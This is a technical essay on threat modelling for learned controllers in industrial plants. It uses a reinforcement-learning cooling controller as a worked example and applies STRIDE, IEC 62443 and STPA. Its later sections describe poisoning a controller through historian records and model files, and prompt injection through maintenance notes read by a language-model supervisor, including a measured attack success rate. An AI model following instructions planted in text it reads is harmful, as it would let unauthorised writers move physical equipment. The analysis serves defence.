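# Threat modelling for learned controllers in cyber-physical systems

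## Learned controllers in industrial plants and what threat modelling asks

A cyber-physical system, such as a power station, a waterworks or a hospital's cooling plant, uses computers to sense and change a physical process. For decades engineers wrote out the rules for those computers. Some plants now let a learned controller, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation, set some of the temperatures, flows and pressures. Threat modelling is the practice of working out how a system could fail or be attacked and deciding what to do about it, preferably while changes are still easy to make. Software engineers have done this since about the turn of the century. It is harder with a learned controller because engineers can't go through the program line by line, as they can with hand-written rules, and ask what happens if each input is false. The program's behaviour lies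 in thousands of numerical weights that were set by training.

### The feedback loop and where it sits

Nearly all industrial control relies on feedback loops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the parts of a loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and run physical processes. In a feedback loop, a sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of water in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command and so changes the physical process, which control engineers call the plant. The sensor then measures the changed plant, and the cycle repeats.

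Because each output affects the next input, an error in measurement becomes an error in the physical process. If a thermometer in a cooling system reads two degrees low, the controller reduces the cooling until the false reading matches the setpoint. The water is then two degrees too warm, although every number on the operator's screen looks right.

Control loops can also be nested, with an outer loop that computes a setpoint and an inner loop that holds it. According to NIST, their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. In a cooling plant, the outer loop might set a chiller's water temperature every few minutes, say to 44°F, while the inner loop continually adjusts the chiller's machinery to hold that temperature. Engineers call the outer loop supervisory. The inner loops often run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that read sensors and drive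 actuators on a short fixed cycle. Where a process can injure people, the plant also has a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and actuators are separate from the ordinary controls. Its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state, usually by shutting it down, when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit.

Engineers classify this equipment using the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, puts sensors and actuators at Level 0 and PLCs at Level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and operator screens for a single process. Level 3 holds site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of the plant's past measurements that often supplies the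 training data for a learned controller. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

CISA also lists typical uses of AI at each level, and all the uses at Levels 2 and 3 end in an alert, a forecast or a recommendation to an operator. A learned controller that writes its own setpoints does a supervisory job with no operator between its output and the equipment. If it runs in the cloud, it also doesn't fit within a single level, because the program runs outside the site while its commands take effect near the lowest level.

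### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

The rule that maps what a controller observes to what it does is its policy. A page of if-then statements is a policy, and so is a neural network. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for arriving at a policy through experience. At each time step the controller receives observations, takes an action, and receives a reward, a single number that the designers have chosen as their measure of success. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the expected return as large as possible:

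$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step that counts, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the controller cannot determine, such as the weather. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of −10 at each of three steps, the return is −10 − 9 − 8.1, or −27.1. For a controller meant to save energy, the reward at each step is minus the energy it used, so the best it can do is bring the total closer to zero.

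Most methods first learn an action value function, $Q(s,a)$, rather than searching over policies directly. This function predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. Given a good $Q$, a better policy is to take the action with the highest predicted value in each state. The new policy produces experience that improves $Q$, and the two steps alternate. This process is called policy iteration, and it usually happens inside a simulator, where a bad action does no harm.

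### BCOOLER, the worked example

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran something close to policy iteration on real buildings. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, collaborated on the controller, called BCOOLER. Because it dates from 2022, it doesn't show what learned controllers can do now. It is still a useful worked example because Luo and colleagues published its list of actions, training schedule, network sizes and many of the faults they ran into, details that vendors tend to keep private.

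BCOOLER controlled chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of a building. A chiller moves the heat from this water into a second loop of water, which carries it to cooling towers outside, where evaporation removes it. On cold days, some plants can cool the water passively, without running the chiller's compressors. A plant can combine these options in many ways, varying how many chillers and towers it runs, how cold it makes the water, and how fast it pumps it. Before BCOOLER, a hand-written program called the Sequence of Operations made these choices using rules of thumb and physics.

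Every five minutes, BCOOLER took in 50 observations and returned 12 actions. The team had picked the observations from 176 available measurements, which covered temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on or off. At one site, the actions included a water temperature between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, the flow through the condenser pumps, the target temperature of the cooling towers, and the number of towers and pumps to run. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

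BCOOLER generated a large set of candidate actions and used neural networks to score them, rather than having a network output an action. Even a coarse grid of settings gives about 10 million combinations, but the program cut these to roughly 100,000 by discarding those that broke fixed limits on the settings. It then combined each remaining candidate with the current observations into a 62-number input for ten neural networks of identical design, trained from different random starting weights. The networks predicted average power use over the next fifteen minutes, along with the measurements that the building's managers wanted kept within bounds. The program dropped every candidate that seemed likely to break a bound and ranked the rest by predicted energy use. In the ranking, it penalised candidates on which the networks disagreed, since disagreement tends to mean that the training data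 contained few similar examples.

The program usually chose the top candidate. In 5% of decisions, it instead drew at random from the promising candidates, favouring those on which the networks disagreed, to gather data on settings for which it had little. At 288 five-minute steps a day, this meant about fourteen deliberate experiments daily on a working cooling plant. The whole decision process had to finish within a minute at each step.

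The team wrote rules by hand to set the number of chillers, rather than leaving that choice to the search, because switching a chiller on or off has effects that last for hours, well past the networks' fifteen-minute horizon. BCOOLER's policy therefore consisted of ten networks, a search procedure, some hand-written rules, and a configuration file that listed the sensors, the permitted actions, the objective and the limits. Anyone who changed any of these changed what the controller did, so analysts who examined only the neural networks would miss most of the places where someone could alter its behaviour.

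BCOOLER sent its commands to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. An operator also had to flip a switch before the building would accept BCOOLER's commands, and the old Sequence of Operations remained available to take back control. The record of what BCOOLER commanded could therefore differ from the record of what the plant did, which matters to anyone trying to reconstruct an incident from only one of them.

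A month of operation yielded around 10,000 training examples, which is very little for a neural network with dozens of inputs. The team had no simulator good enough to make up the difference. They retrained the networks every day on the data collected up to that day, and the next day's policy came from the retrained networks. Yesterday's measurements thus shaped today's controller. For a threat modeller this is probably the most important fact about the design. The sensors feed two things at once, the decision of the moment and, a day later, the program that makes the decisions. (The measurements also had faults enough of their own without any attacker.)

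Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and a plant that served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the Sequence of Operations ran on alternate days, and the team excluded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the Sequence of Operations at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept measurements within bounds about as well.

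The field trial was carefully designed, and the comparison was if anything a difficult test for BCOOLER, since engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand. Savings were larger when the weather was cool and the load was light, and smaller when the equipment ran near capacity and left the controller fewer choices. Savings at one site grew during the trial, but the team could not tell whether more data, software fixes or autumn weather caused the increase.

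Some of the saving can be traced to the condenser water temperature. The old rules kept its setpoint fixed, but BCOOLER usually set it lower, so the cooling towers drew more power, the chillers drew less, and the total fell. This trade-off is sensible, and an engineer who sees it can explain it, but no one programmed it in. The explanation came after the behaviour, whereas engineers who write rules by hand have their reasons before the controller acts.

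The trials measured energy and comfort in ordinary operation. They did not test what happens when someone interferes, so the 9% and 13% figures are not evidence about that either way.

### Learned controllers in use now

A learned controller's mistakes are less dangerous in a cooling plant, where an hour of warm water leads to complaints, than in the more recent case, a gas plant. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced in October that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Acid gas removal strips carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, typically by washing the gas with an amine solution and then heating the solution with steam to drive off the impurities. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous, so a fault in the process can hurt people.

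Yokogawa's engineers took a different approach from Luo and colleagues. They first built a simulator of the plant, then used it to train the agents and check their reliability. Next, they connected the agents to the company's existing control system, which kept the plant's own safety functions in force, and extended autonomous control in three phases until it covered the core of the process. Yokogawa reports that early results include 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, around 5% lower power use, steadier operation and far fewer manual interventions.

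These figures come from the vendor, Yokogawa, which said when it published them that a detailed evaluation was still in progress. The announcement describes no comparison like the alternating days of the BCOOLER trials, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents and how much from the attention that any plant gets during a refit. The announcement does establish that by late 2025 learned controllers were running the core of a hazardous process at a major gas plant.

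It is harder to say how common this has become. The closest thing to a count is *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a survey that the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, presented in October 2026 with the security vendor OPSWAT. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could do so.

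Both 26% figures are shares of operational AI deployments, not of all industrial firms. If each organisation had one deployment and all of the 37% were past the pilot stage, roughly 10% of organisations, or slightly fewer, would have an AI system with write access, and about as many again would not know whether they had one. The true shares are likely lower because some of the 37% were only running pilots. The write-access figure would also include systems that don't use reinforcement learning, such as one that writes a single forecast into a single register.

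Even so, the unsure group is more troubling, because a plant that knows its AI system can send commands can at least add checks on those commands. Hoffman, the report's author, attributes the uncertainty to how these systems are assembled. Different companies typically provide the AI platform, the cloud hosting and the automation, and none of them documents whether the combined system can reach the controls.

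### Threats, hazards and the four questions

Engineers who analyse such a system distinguish between hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk, words that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss, whatever its cause. In the complex with the clinic, if the water reaching the clinic is too warm to cool it, that state is a hazard whether a sensor has drifted, a pump has broken or an intruder has interfered. A threat is a way someone could deliberately cause a loss, for instance by altering the temperature reading on its way to the controller. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as a controller that accepts readings without checking where they came from. Risk combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be.

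Safety engineers traditionally start from hazards and security engineers from threats, often in different departments. CISA likewise uses "safety" for physical harm to people and property, and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Neither starting point is enough for a learned controller. The water in the clinic could run warm because someone falsified a reading, because a sensor drifted, or because the policy had learned to save energy by letting it warm up, which nobody had ruled out. A team that lists only attackers will miss the last two causes. Listing only malfunctions tends to lead a team to treat sensor errors as independent accidents, when an attacker can falsify several readings so that they agree.

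Risk depends on what a plant can fall back on. The buildings that BCOOLER cooled had a complete rule-based controller in reserve. Many operators are less sure of their fallback. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) summarises a separate SANS survey of 696 practitioners, in which only 15% said that their critical processes could maintain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central control, and 40% did not know. Switching off a suspect controller is an easy remedy in a plant with a complete fallback, but in a plant without a dependable one it may itself be a loss.

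The most widely used outline for the whole analysis is a set of four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014, building on earlier work at Microsoft. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) asks people not to reword the questions and explains why.

The opening question is "What are we working on?" Many people say "building" instead of "working on", but Shostack objects that "building" invites a team to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to change, when it could concentrate on the part it is working on now. This advice fits a controller that retrains every day fairly well, because no version of it is ever finished. Shostack's preference for a narrow scope is harder to accept in a plant. He grants that some threats show up only when someone looks at the whole system, but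 warns that the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings the team can act on. That warning is fair for a team writing a phone app, but in a plant where the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor each look after their own part, the missing knowledge is about the whole system, and someone has to gather it. Few companies have done so. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a survey sponsored by two security vendors, only 11.9% of respondents had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could reach the physical process, upset a safety system or interrupt operations.

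The next question is "What can go wrong?" The wording is deliberately loose. Shostack has seen technical staff get stuck on what counts as a threat, and this wording lets them avoid that argument. It also suits learned controllers because it covers hazards as well as threats, so the answer should include both a sensor that has drifted and one whose readings have been falsified.

Shostack's four answers to "What are we going to do about it?" are to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. With a controller like BCOOLER, mitigation might mean checking every command before it reaches the equipment. Elimination might mean removing write access, so that the program recommends setpoints and a person enters them, which would require someone's attention every five minutes. An owner might accept the risk of slightly warm rooms in a shopping centre but not in the clinic. Transfer usually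 means insurance or a contract, which shifts the financial loss but doesn't keep the building cool. Shostack also considers a decision to do nothing a valid result, provided the team writes down why.

The framework's last question is "Did we do a good job?", which covers whether the work was effective and worth the time. For ordinary software, a team can look at penetration tests and incident reports over the following months. This is harder for a learned controller that retrains daily, because a policy tested on Monday will have changed by Friday. Most organisations have not yet reached the stage of testing. In the Nozomi Networks survey, just over a third of respondents had any controls meant to protect their AI tools from manipulation, and only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

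## Breaking the system down by data flows and trust boundaries

Nobody can list everything that could go wrong with a cooling plant by considering it as a whole, so security engineers draw the system and examine the drawing one part at a time. Most use a data-flow diagram, borrowed from software design, which has four kinds of element. An external entity is anything outside the designers' control that sends or receives data, such as a person or another company's service. A process is running code. A data store holds data at rest, in a file or a database, and a data flow is an arrow showing information moving between the other elements. Security engineers add a dotted line, called a trust boundary, wherever data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, puts this line where the two sides run with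 different privileges, and says a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements.

### The STRIDE checklist

Once the diagram exists, the team needs a way of getting from boxes and arrows to threats. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised the most widely used one at Microsoft in the late 1990s. STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types, and each type breaks a property that a secure system should have:

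- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, and it breaks authentication.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, and it breaks integrity.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise, and it breaks non-repudiation.
- Information disclosure exposes data to people who have no right to it, and it breaks confidentiality.
- Denial of service makes a system unavailable, and it breaks availability.
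- Elevation of privilege gives someone powers beyond their permissions, and it breaks authorisation.

Checking all six types against every element would waste effort, because some combinations make no sense. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for Microsoft's developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, lists the types that apply to each kind of element. External entities are subject to spoofing and repudiation, since an intruder can impersonate an operator and an operator can deny having pressed a button. Data flows and data stores are subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes are subject to all six. Shostack adds repudiation for any data store that serves as a log, because deleting the log also deletes the evidence of the actions it recorded.

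This produces a long list of threats mechanically. Even a tiny diagram yields at least 18, according to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, and most of them turn out not to matter, so the main work is reviewing them. Microsoft's trainers had earlier asked staff to brainstorm, and Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) reports that staff did much better with some structure, though it gives no figures. The matching of threat types to diagram elements came from an unpublished analysis of security flaws. Shostack says it fits the problems for which Microsoft issues updates and may not fit anyone else's, so for an industrial plant it is a starting point.

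None of the four elements clearly fits a sensor or a valve. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 26 computing students looked for threats to a wearable companion robot. One group used ordinary diagrams, and the other had two extra elements, a "physical link" for sensors and actuators and an "interface" for communication ports. In the group with ordinary diagrams, 58% left out the robot's microphone, and the rest disagreed about whether it was a process or an external entity. Nearly everyone in the other group drew it. That group also found about 50 relevant attack scenarios per student, against 27. Part of the difference may come from the group's software, which had ready-made symbols for parts such as microphones and loudspeakers that reminded students what to look for. For a plant,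 it hardly matters whether the notation or the reminder helped, because nobody examines the threats to a sensor that is missing from the diagram.

### Zones and conduits

Control engineers have their own way of dividing a system, which starts from equipment and networks and comes from IEC 62443, an international series of standards on industrial security. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment. According to the summary in IEC (2020), a plant must define the system under consideration, partition it into zones and conduits, assess the risk of each, set a target security level for each, and document the resulting requirements. A zone is a group of assets with similar security needs, such as the controllers in one chiller hall. ISA (2020), which publishes the American edition, defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements.

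The security levels run from 1 to 4 according to the attacker's capability (*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems*, 2026). Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, and level 4 against well-funded specialists in industrial systems. The owner compares each zone's target level with what its equipment can provide, and adds measures to make up any shortfall.

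*Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, a guide from the industrial security company Dragos, describes an initial assessment that helps the owner draw the zones, followed by a detailed one that sets the target levels. The owner can choose the assessment method under the standard, so a team can use STRIDE. The agriculture study does this for sensor-controlled growing facilities, using STRIDE to list threats and zones to place countermeasures.

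Trust boundaries and zone edges often fall in the same place. Drawing a trust boundary on a software team's diagram doesn't commit anyone to anything, whereas a zone has a target security level, and the procedure published by ISA ends with the asset owner's approval.

### The cooling plant, part by part

Luo and colleagues describe what each part of BCOOLER did but not how the computers were networked, so an analyst has to judge where the trust boundaries fall. Suppose the learning software runs on the AI provider's computers and everything else runs in the building.

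Readings travel from the sensors, which ordinary notation treats as external entities, over the control network to the building management system, a process. A trust boundary belongs between the sensors and this system because anyone who can reach the wiring or the network can alter a reading, and the system has no other source for the water temperature. The system sends one copy of the readings to the historian, a data store. Another copy crosses the boundary between the building and the AI provider to the inference service, the process that runs the trained networks and picks the actions.

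Once a day the training job, another process, reads the historian's records across the same boundary. It also reads the configuration file, a data store that the provider's engineers edit, and writes the retrained networks to the model file. The inference service loads the model file and the configuration file, combines them with the live readings, and sends setpoints back across the boundary to the building management system. The building management system runs its own checks, then passes the commands to the chillers, pumps and towers. It also shows the plant's state to the operator, who controls the switch for BCOOLER.

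There should also be a trust boundary between the operator's screen and the building management system, which has to verify who is using the screen. Another should separate the training job from the inference service, because many different engineers and data tools may need access to training, but very few need access to a program that moves equipment.

This gives three processes, three data stores, four external entities (the sensors, the equipment, the operator and the provider's engineers) and thirteen flows. With the 2006 matching, the number of threats to consider is

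$$3 \times 6 + 3 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 + 13 \times 3 = 74$$

An analyst can dismiss or merge most of the 74. Eight that deserve attention are these:

| Part | Threat type | Access assumed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings on their way to the building management system | Tampering | The control network | Wrong setpoints today and false training examples tomorrow |
| Historian | Tampering | Permission to edit past records | A different policy later, although every current reading is right |
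| Model file | Tampering | The provider's file storage | A different policy as soon as the inference service loads the file |
| Inference service | Spoofing | The channel that carries setpoints | The building obeys another program |
| Inference service | Denial of service | The link between building and provider | The plant returns to its old rules and uses more energy |
| Building management system | Elevation of privilege | An account meant only for sending setpoints | Someone changes safety checks or equipment outside BCOOLER's 12 actions |
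| Operator | Repudiation | A shared login | Nobody can establish who switched BCOOLER on or off |
| Historian | Information disclosure | Permission to read past records | An outsider learns when the building is busy and how the plant responds |

STRIDE does not rank these threats, and their order would differ from plant to plant. Cutting the link to the provider makes this building use some extra electricity. In a plant without a dependable fallback, the same threat could rank first.

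### What learning adds

Six of the eight rows could appear in a threat model of any remotely controlled building. The other two, tampering with the historian and tampering with the model file, are there because the controller learns.

Hernan and colleagues warn against diagrams in which data enters a store and nothing reads it, because the diagram has left out part of the system. In a conventional plant, the historian's readers are usually people who write reports and investigate faults, so its data has little direct effect on the equipment. A training job also reads the historian, but its output goes back to the equipment, which gives anyone who can edit old records a slow way to influence future setpoints. An access list drawn up when the historian only fed reports may therefore be far too permissive.

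Because each day's training used all the data collected so far, a false record would also affect every later training run until somebody found and removed it. An engineer who restored last week's model file after an incident would have a sound controller for about a day, until the next training run used the same records. Finding out how many false records it takes to change a policy requires experiments on poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.

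Hernan and colleagues also advise spending less effort on flows that stay inside a single trust boundary. This is sensible for the sales database in their example but not for a learned controller, because the flow from the training job to the model file carries the entire policy the controller will run, yet may never leave the provider's premises.

The model file affects the plant more like the program in a PLC than like the ordinary data file a computer administrator sees. It should have the same protection as a PLC program, with few people able to write to it and a record of every change. Plants usually have an engineer approve changes to control logic, but there is little time for that when the file changes every night. Luo and colleagues relied on automated tests instead. They wrote down a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce, for example that running two chillers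 under a light load uses more energy than running one. They averaged the model's errors on these into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The team built the tests to catch models that ignored the effects of their own actions, and the tests would probably catch crude tampering too. But an average over dozens of relationships can look normal even when one of them is badly wrong. A digital signature can prove that the file came from the training job, but nothing about the records the job used.

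The configuration file, with its 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, needs the same care. In IEC 62443 terms, the owner should set the provider's target security level at least as high as that of the zone that receives the setpoints. A level based on the sensitivity of the provider's data would be too low.

### Assets across the machine-learning life cycle

A single box marked "training data" leaves out a lot of detail, so *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) starts by listing what a machine-learning project produces and uses, from the first requirements to maintenance of the running model. Its data assets are the requirements, the raw data, the labelled data the model learns from, the validation data that help decide when to stop training, the augmented data engineers generate to add variety, the held-out test cases that check the model in service, and the inferences (the model's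 outputs).

For each asset, the analyst asks how it can fail, which security property the failure would break, and which STRIDE threat corresponds to that property. The assets fail in different ways. An attacker may have to change many labelled examples to shift a model, but altering a single validation item can end training too early.

Mauri and Damiani also redefine the six properties for machine learning. Authenticity means that an output verifiably came from the model, and non-repudiation means that nobody can deny it did. Integrity means that no unauthorised party can change or add to the information used at any stage of the life cycle. Confidentiality means that using the model reveals nothing except its input and output, and authorisation restricts who may submit inputs and receive outputs. Availability changes the most, because a model is available only if its outputs are useful and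 clearly different from random noise. By that definition, a controller that delivers useless setpoints every five minutes is unavailable, even if the network monitor reports no faults.

The industrial case is a system for predicting equipment failures at Light-source, a European renewable energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to a logger card, which signs them. The company's own platform processes the readings and forwards them to an outside analytics platform, which trains the model and generates predictions. Staff read the predictions on a dashboard and plan maintenance.

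For the stream of training data, the method singles out integrity and authenticity, and the corresponding threats of tampering and spoofing. Mauri and Damiani distinguish two kinds of tampering. An attacker could inject false readings, but the loggers' signatures block that. An attacker could also leave the readings alone and flip the labels that match each reading to an outcome. The signatures don't prevent this, because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed.

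Mauri and Damiani then score both threats with DREAD, which averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing gets 4.0 out of 10 and tampering 4.4. The difference means little, since Mauri and Damiani concede that DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and Shostack complains that the technique adds up numbers without defining their scales. The discovery about labels is more useful than the scores, but it comes from a single case that the method's inventors worked through on paper, without a comparison against ordinary STRIDE. It is therefore unclear how often an analyst using the longer asset list would find something that a careful analyst with a plain diagram would miss.

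BCOOLER, which had no human labels, would have the same weakness. Its training job calculated each example's label, the average power use over the next fifteen minutes, from later measurements. The team also repaired faulty data by recalculating some values and inferring others from related sensors. Even if every sensor in the building signed its readings, the signatures would not cover the numbers the networks learned from.

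Each item on an asset list also needs someone to look after it. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to a pedestrian-detection system and assigns security duties to eight roles, from the business stakeholder to a dedicated security engineer. In a building where one company supplies the controls and another the learning software, those roles would be split between the two companies, and their contract would have to specify who protects the historian.

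### When the supervisor reads text

BCOOLER took in 50 numbers. A language model in the same position could also read maintenance notes, alarm messages, equipment manuals and supplier emails, and these added inputs would change the data-flow diagram more than the switch in algorithm would.

The closest evidence on how well current methods work comes from outside industrial control. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched the literature for threat-modelling methods suited to generative AI, narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight, and tried three methods on one company's system. The system reads customers' emails and writes market reports, and has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They compared the results with a list of the ten main risks of language-model applications from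 OWASP, a software security foundation. Nine of the ten applied to the system.

All three methods identified disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and excessive use of computing resources. Two also identified prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads. None identified the other five risks: weaknesses in the supply chain, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency (more power to act than the task needs), leaks of the model's own instructions, and misinformation.

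Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software tool, and gave all three their lowest marks for threats that involve people as well as technology. These ratings are first impressions, since the team had read a report on the methods but had not used them. The coverage results rest on one business system and on the researchers' judgement of which finding matched which risk. Even so, two of the five gaps are worrying for a plant, where the consequences go beyond the embarrassment of a mistake in a market report. Unsafe handling of output could let a language model's text set the position of a valve, and excessive agency could give the model access to valves that its task doesn't involve.

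With BCOOLER, a contractor's maintenance note is harmless to the controller because no process that chooses setpoints reads it. If a language model that reads the note helps choose setpoints, the note becomes an input to control. The contractor has permission to write notes but not to change setpoints, so a note that influences the model is an elevation of privilege, one that requires no stolen password or altered file. The trust boundary therefore has to include everyone who can write anything the model will read, including the supplier of a manual downloaded years ago. Engineers have no check for text comparable to the range check that can automatically reject a temperature of 400°F.

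Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) adapt the six categories to language models in *STRIDE-AI*, a separate framework with the same title as Mauri and Damiani's. They treat bypassing a model's safety training as a form of elevation of privilege. In their test on a chatbot that took in customers' emails, cleaning the incoming text and marking it off from the model's instructions cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%. The test used one small model in a sandbox, and the framework does not yet cover reinforcement learning. A residual rate near 15% would be unacceptable for a program that writes setpoints.

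It helps to draw each source of text as a separate flow into the language model, with its authors as external entities, and each kind of equipment the model can command as a separate flow out. Drawing the model as one process doesn't help, because all six threats apply to it and every input mixes with every other. With the flows separated, the team can ask whether each author should be able to influence each kind of equipment. If not, the designers can split the supervisor so that, for example, the part that reads suppliers' emails has no route to the chillers.

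### When every flow is authentic

Luo and colleagues report a case that tests this approach. Each chiller had a sensor for the water leaving it, and a master sensor measured the supply water in the common pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so when that chiller was set to 45°F, the master sensor showed 43°F, which was colder than necessary. Their controller, BCOOLER, learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to 45°F and saved energy.

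Luo and colleagues present this as a success, which it was if the master sensor was accurate. If the master sensor had drifted and was reading 2°F low, the same learned correction would have sent out water at 47°F while the master sensor showed 45°F. The old rules would have kept the water within the limit by holding the chiller at 45°F on its own accurate sensor. Two degrees may not matter much in a shopping centre, but the same kind of error could be dangerous in a process with a narrow safety margin.

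STRIDE finds nothing wrong here. Nobody has impersonated anyone or altered any data, the logs are complete, nothing has leaked, every service is running, and no one has exceeded their permissions. The setpoint of 47°F is also within BCOOLER's permitted range of 40 to 52°F. A data-flow diagram shows where information comes from, where it goes and who can change it on the way. It doesn't show whether a reading is accurate or whether a command suits the state of the plant. It also leaves out the water. Commands leave the diagram at the chillers and readings enter it at the sensors, so the diagram doesn't show the feedback loop between them that turns a measurement error into a physical one.

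Hernan and colleagues admit a related weakness, that threats often appear only when joining systems breaks an assumption one of them relied on. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes the same point in its review of STRIDE applied to a power-grid testbed, where the method worked well for single components but could miss threats that arise between them.

Defenders of the method reply that it was meant for deliberate attacks, not for faults such as a drifting sensor. Consistent with this, Shostack does not claim that matching threats to elements works for every problem, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* warns that STRIDE may miss important design flaws even when the threat is an attacker. Defenders suggest pairing the diagram with a hazard analysis such as STPA, which starts from losses and works back to the control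 actions that could cause them. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2024) cites earlier reviews that also found no single method that covers every threat to such systems. Industrial practice already tends to consider accidental events as well as malicious acts. For example, InstMC's *cyber security in industry*, an overview of IEC 62443 from a British institute for measurement and control engineers, includes both in the security risk assessment.

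The reply is fair given the method's purpose, but it can encourage a plant to assign the two analyses to separate departments and do nothing more. Someone who can reach the master sensor can also make it read low by cooling its housing. The sensor then accurately reports its own temperature, every signature is valid, and the controller responds just as it would to drift. The security team is looking for altered data and the safety team for worn instruments, so each could reasonably leave this case to the other.

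## Breaking the system down by control actions

An analyst can start from the loss to avoid missing cases like the cooled sensor housing, which the safety and security teams might each leave to the other. If the clinic's water is too warm, the analyst first identifies which command could have caused it. The analyst then considers whether a worn instrument or an intruder was behind that command, and records both possibilities in the same document.

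System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem, so the method can find accidents in which every part works as designed. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, nuclear plants and driverless cars.

### From losses to requirements

The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders refuse to accept. *Protecting Chiller Systems from Cyberattack Using a Systems Thinking Approach* (Khan and Madnick, 2022) analyses an industrial site with 14 chillers and lists three losses: injury to personnel, damage to critical equipment, and failure to deliver chilled water. The owner of a building that contains a clinic would also list harm to patients.

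The next step is to list the hazards, assuming worst-case surroundings. Each hazard must be something the designers can control. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, because engineers can prevent the release but can't choose the wind direction. For the clinic, the main hazard is again supply water too warm to cool it. A failed pump doesn't go on the list, because naming one cause this early makes the others easy to overlook. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, here that the supply water must stay cold enough to cool the clinic.

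The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops in which each controller sits above whatever it controls, with commands running down and measurements running up. At the cooling plant, the operator is at the top, followed by BCOOLER, the building management system, the chillers' controllers, and the water, which the data-flow diagram left out. Khan and Madnick extend the structure upwards through plant engineers and managers to government regulators, since they also give instructions and receive reports.

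Each controller in the diagram gets a set of duties that together should enforce the constraints. It also has a process model, which contains its assumptions about the thing it controls, and it needs enough feedback to keep that model correct. Sometimes just drawing the arrows reveals gaps. Suppose BCOOLER sends a setpoint of 47°F and the building management system lowers it to 45°F. Unless the altered value is sent back to BCOOLER, the training job will learn from a command that the plant never carried out.

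Once the diagram is finished, the analyst checks each command for unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard if it is missing or wrong, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. For each unsafe control action, the analyst must record the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because designers would not include a command that was unsafe in all circumstances.

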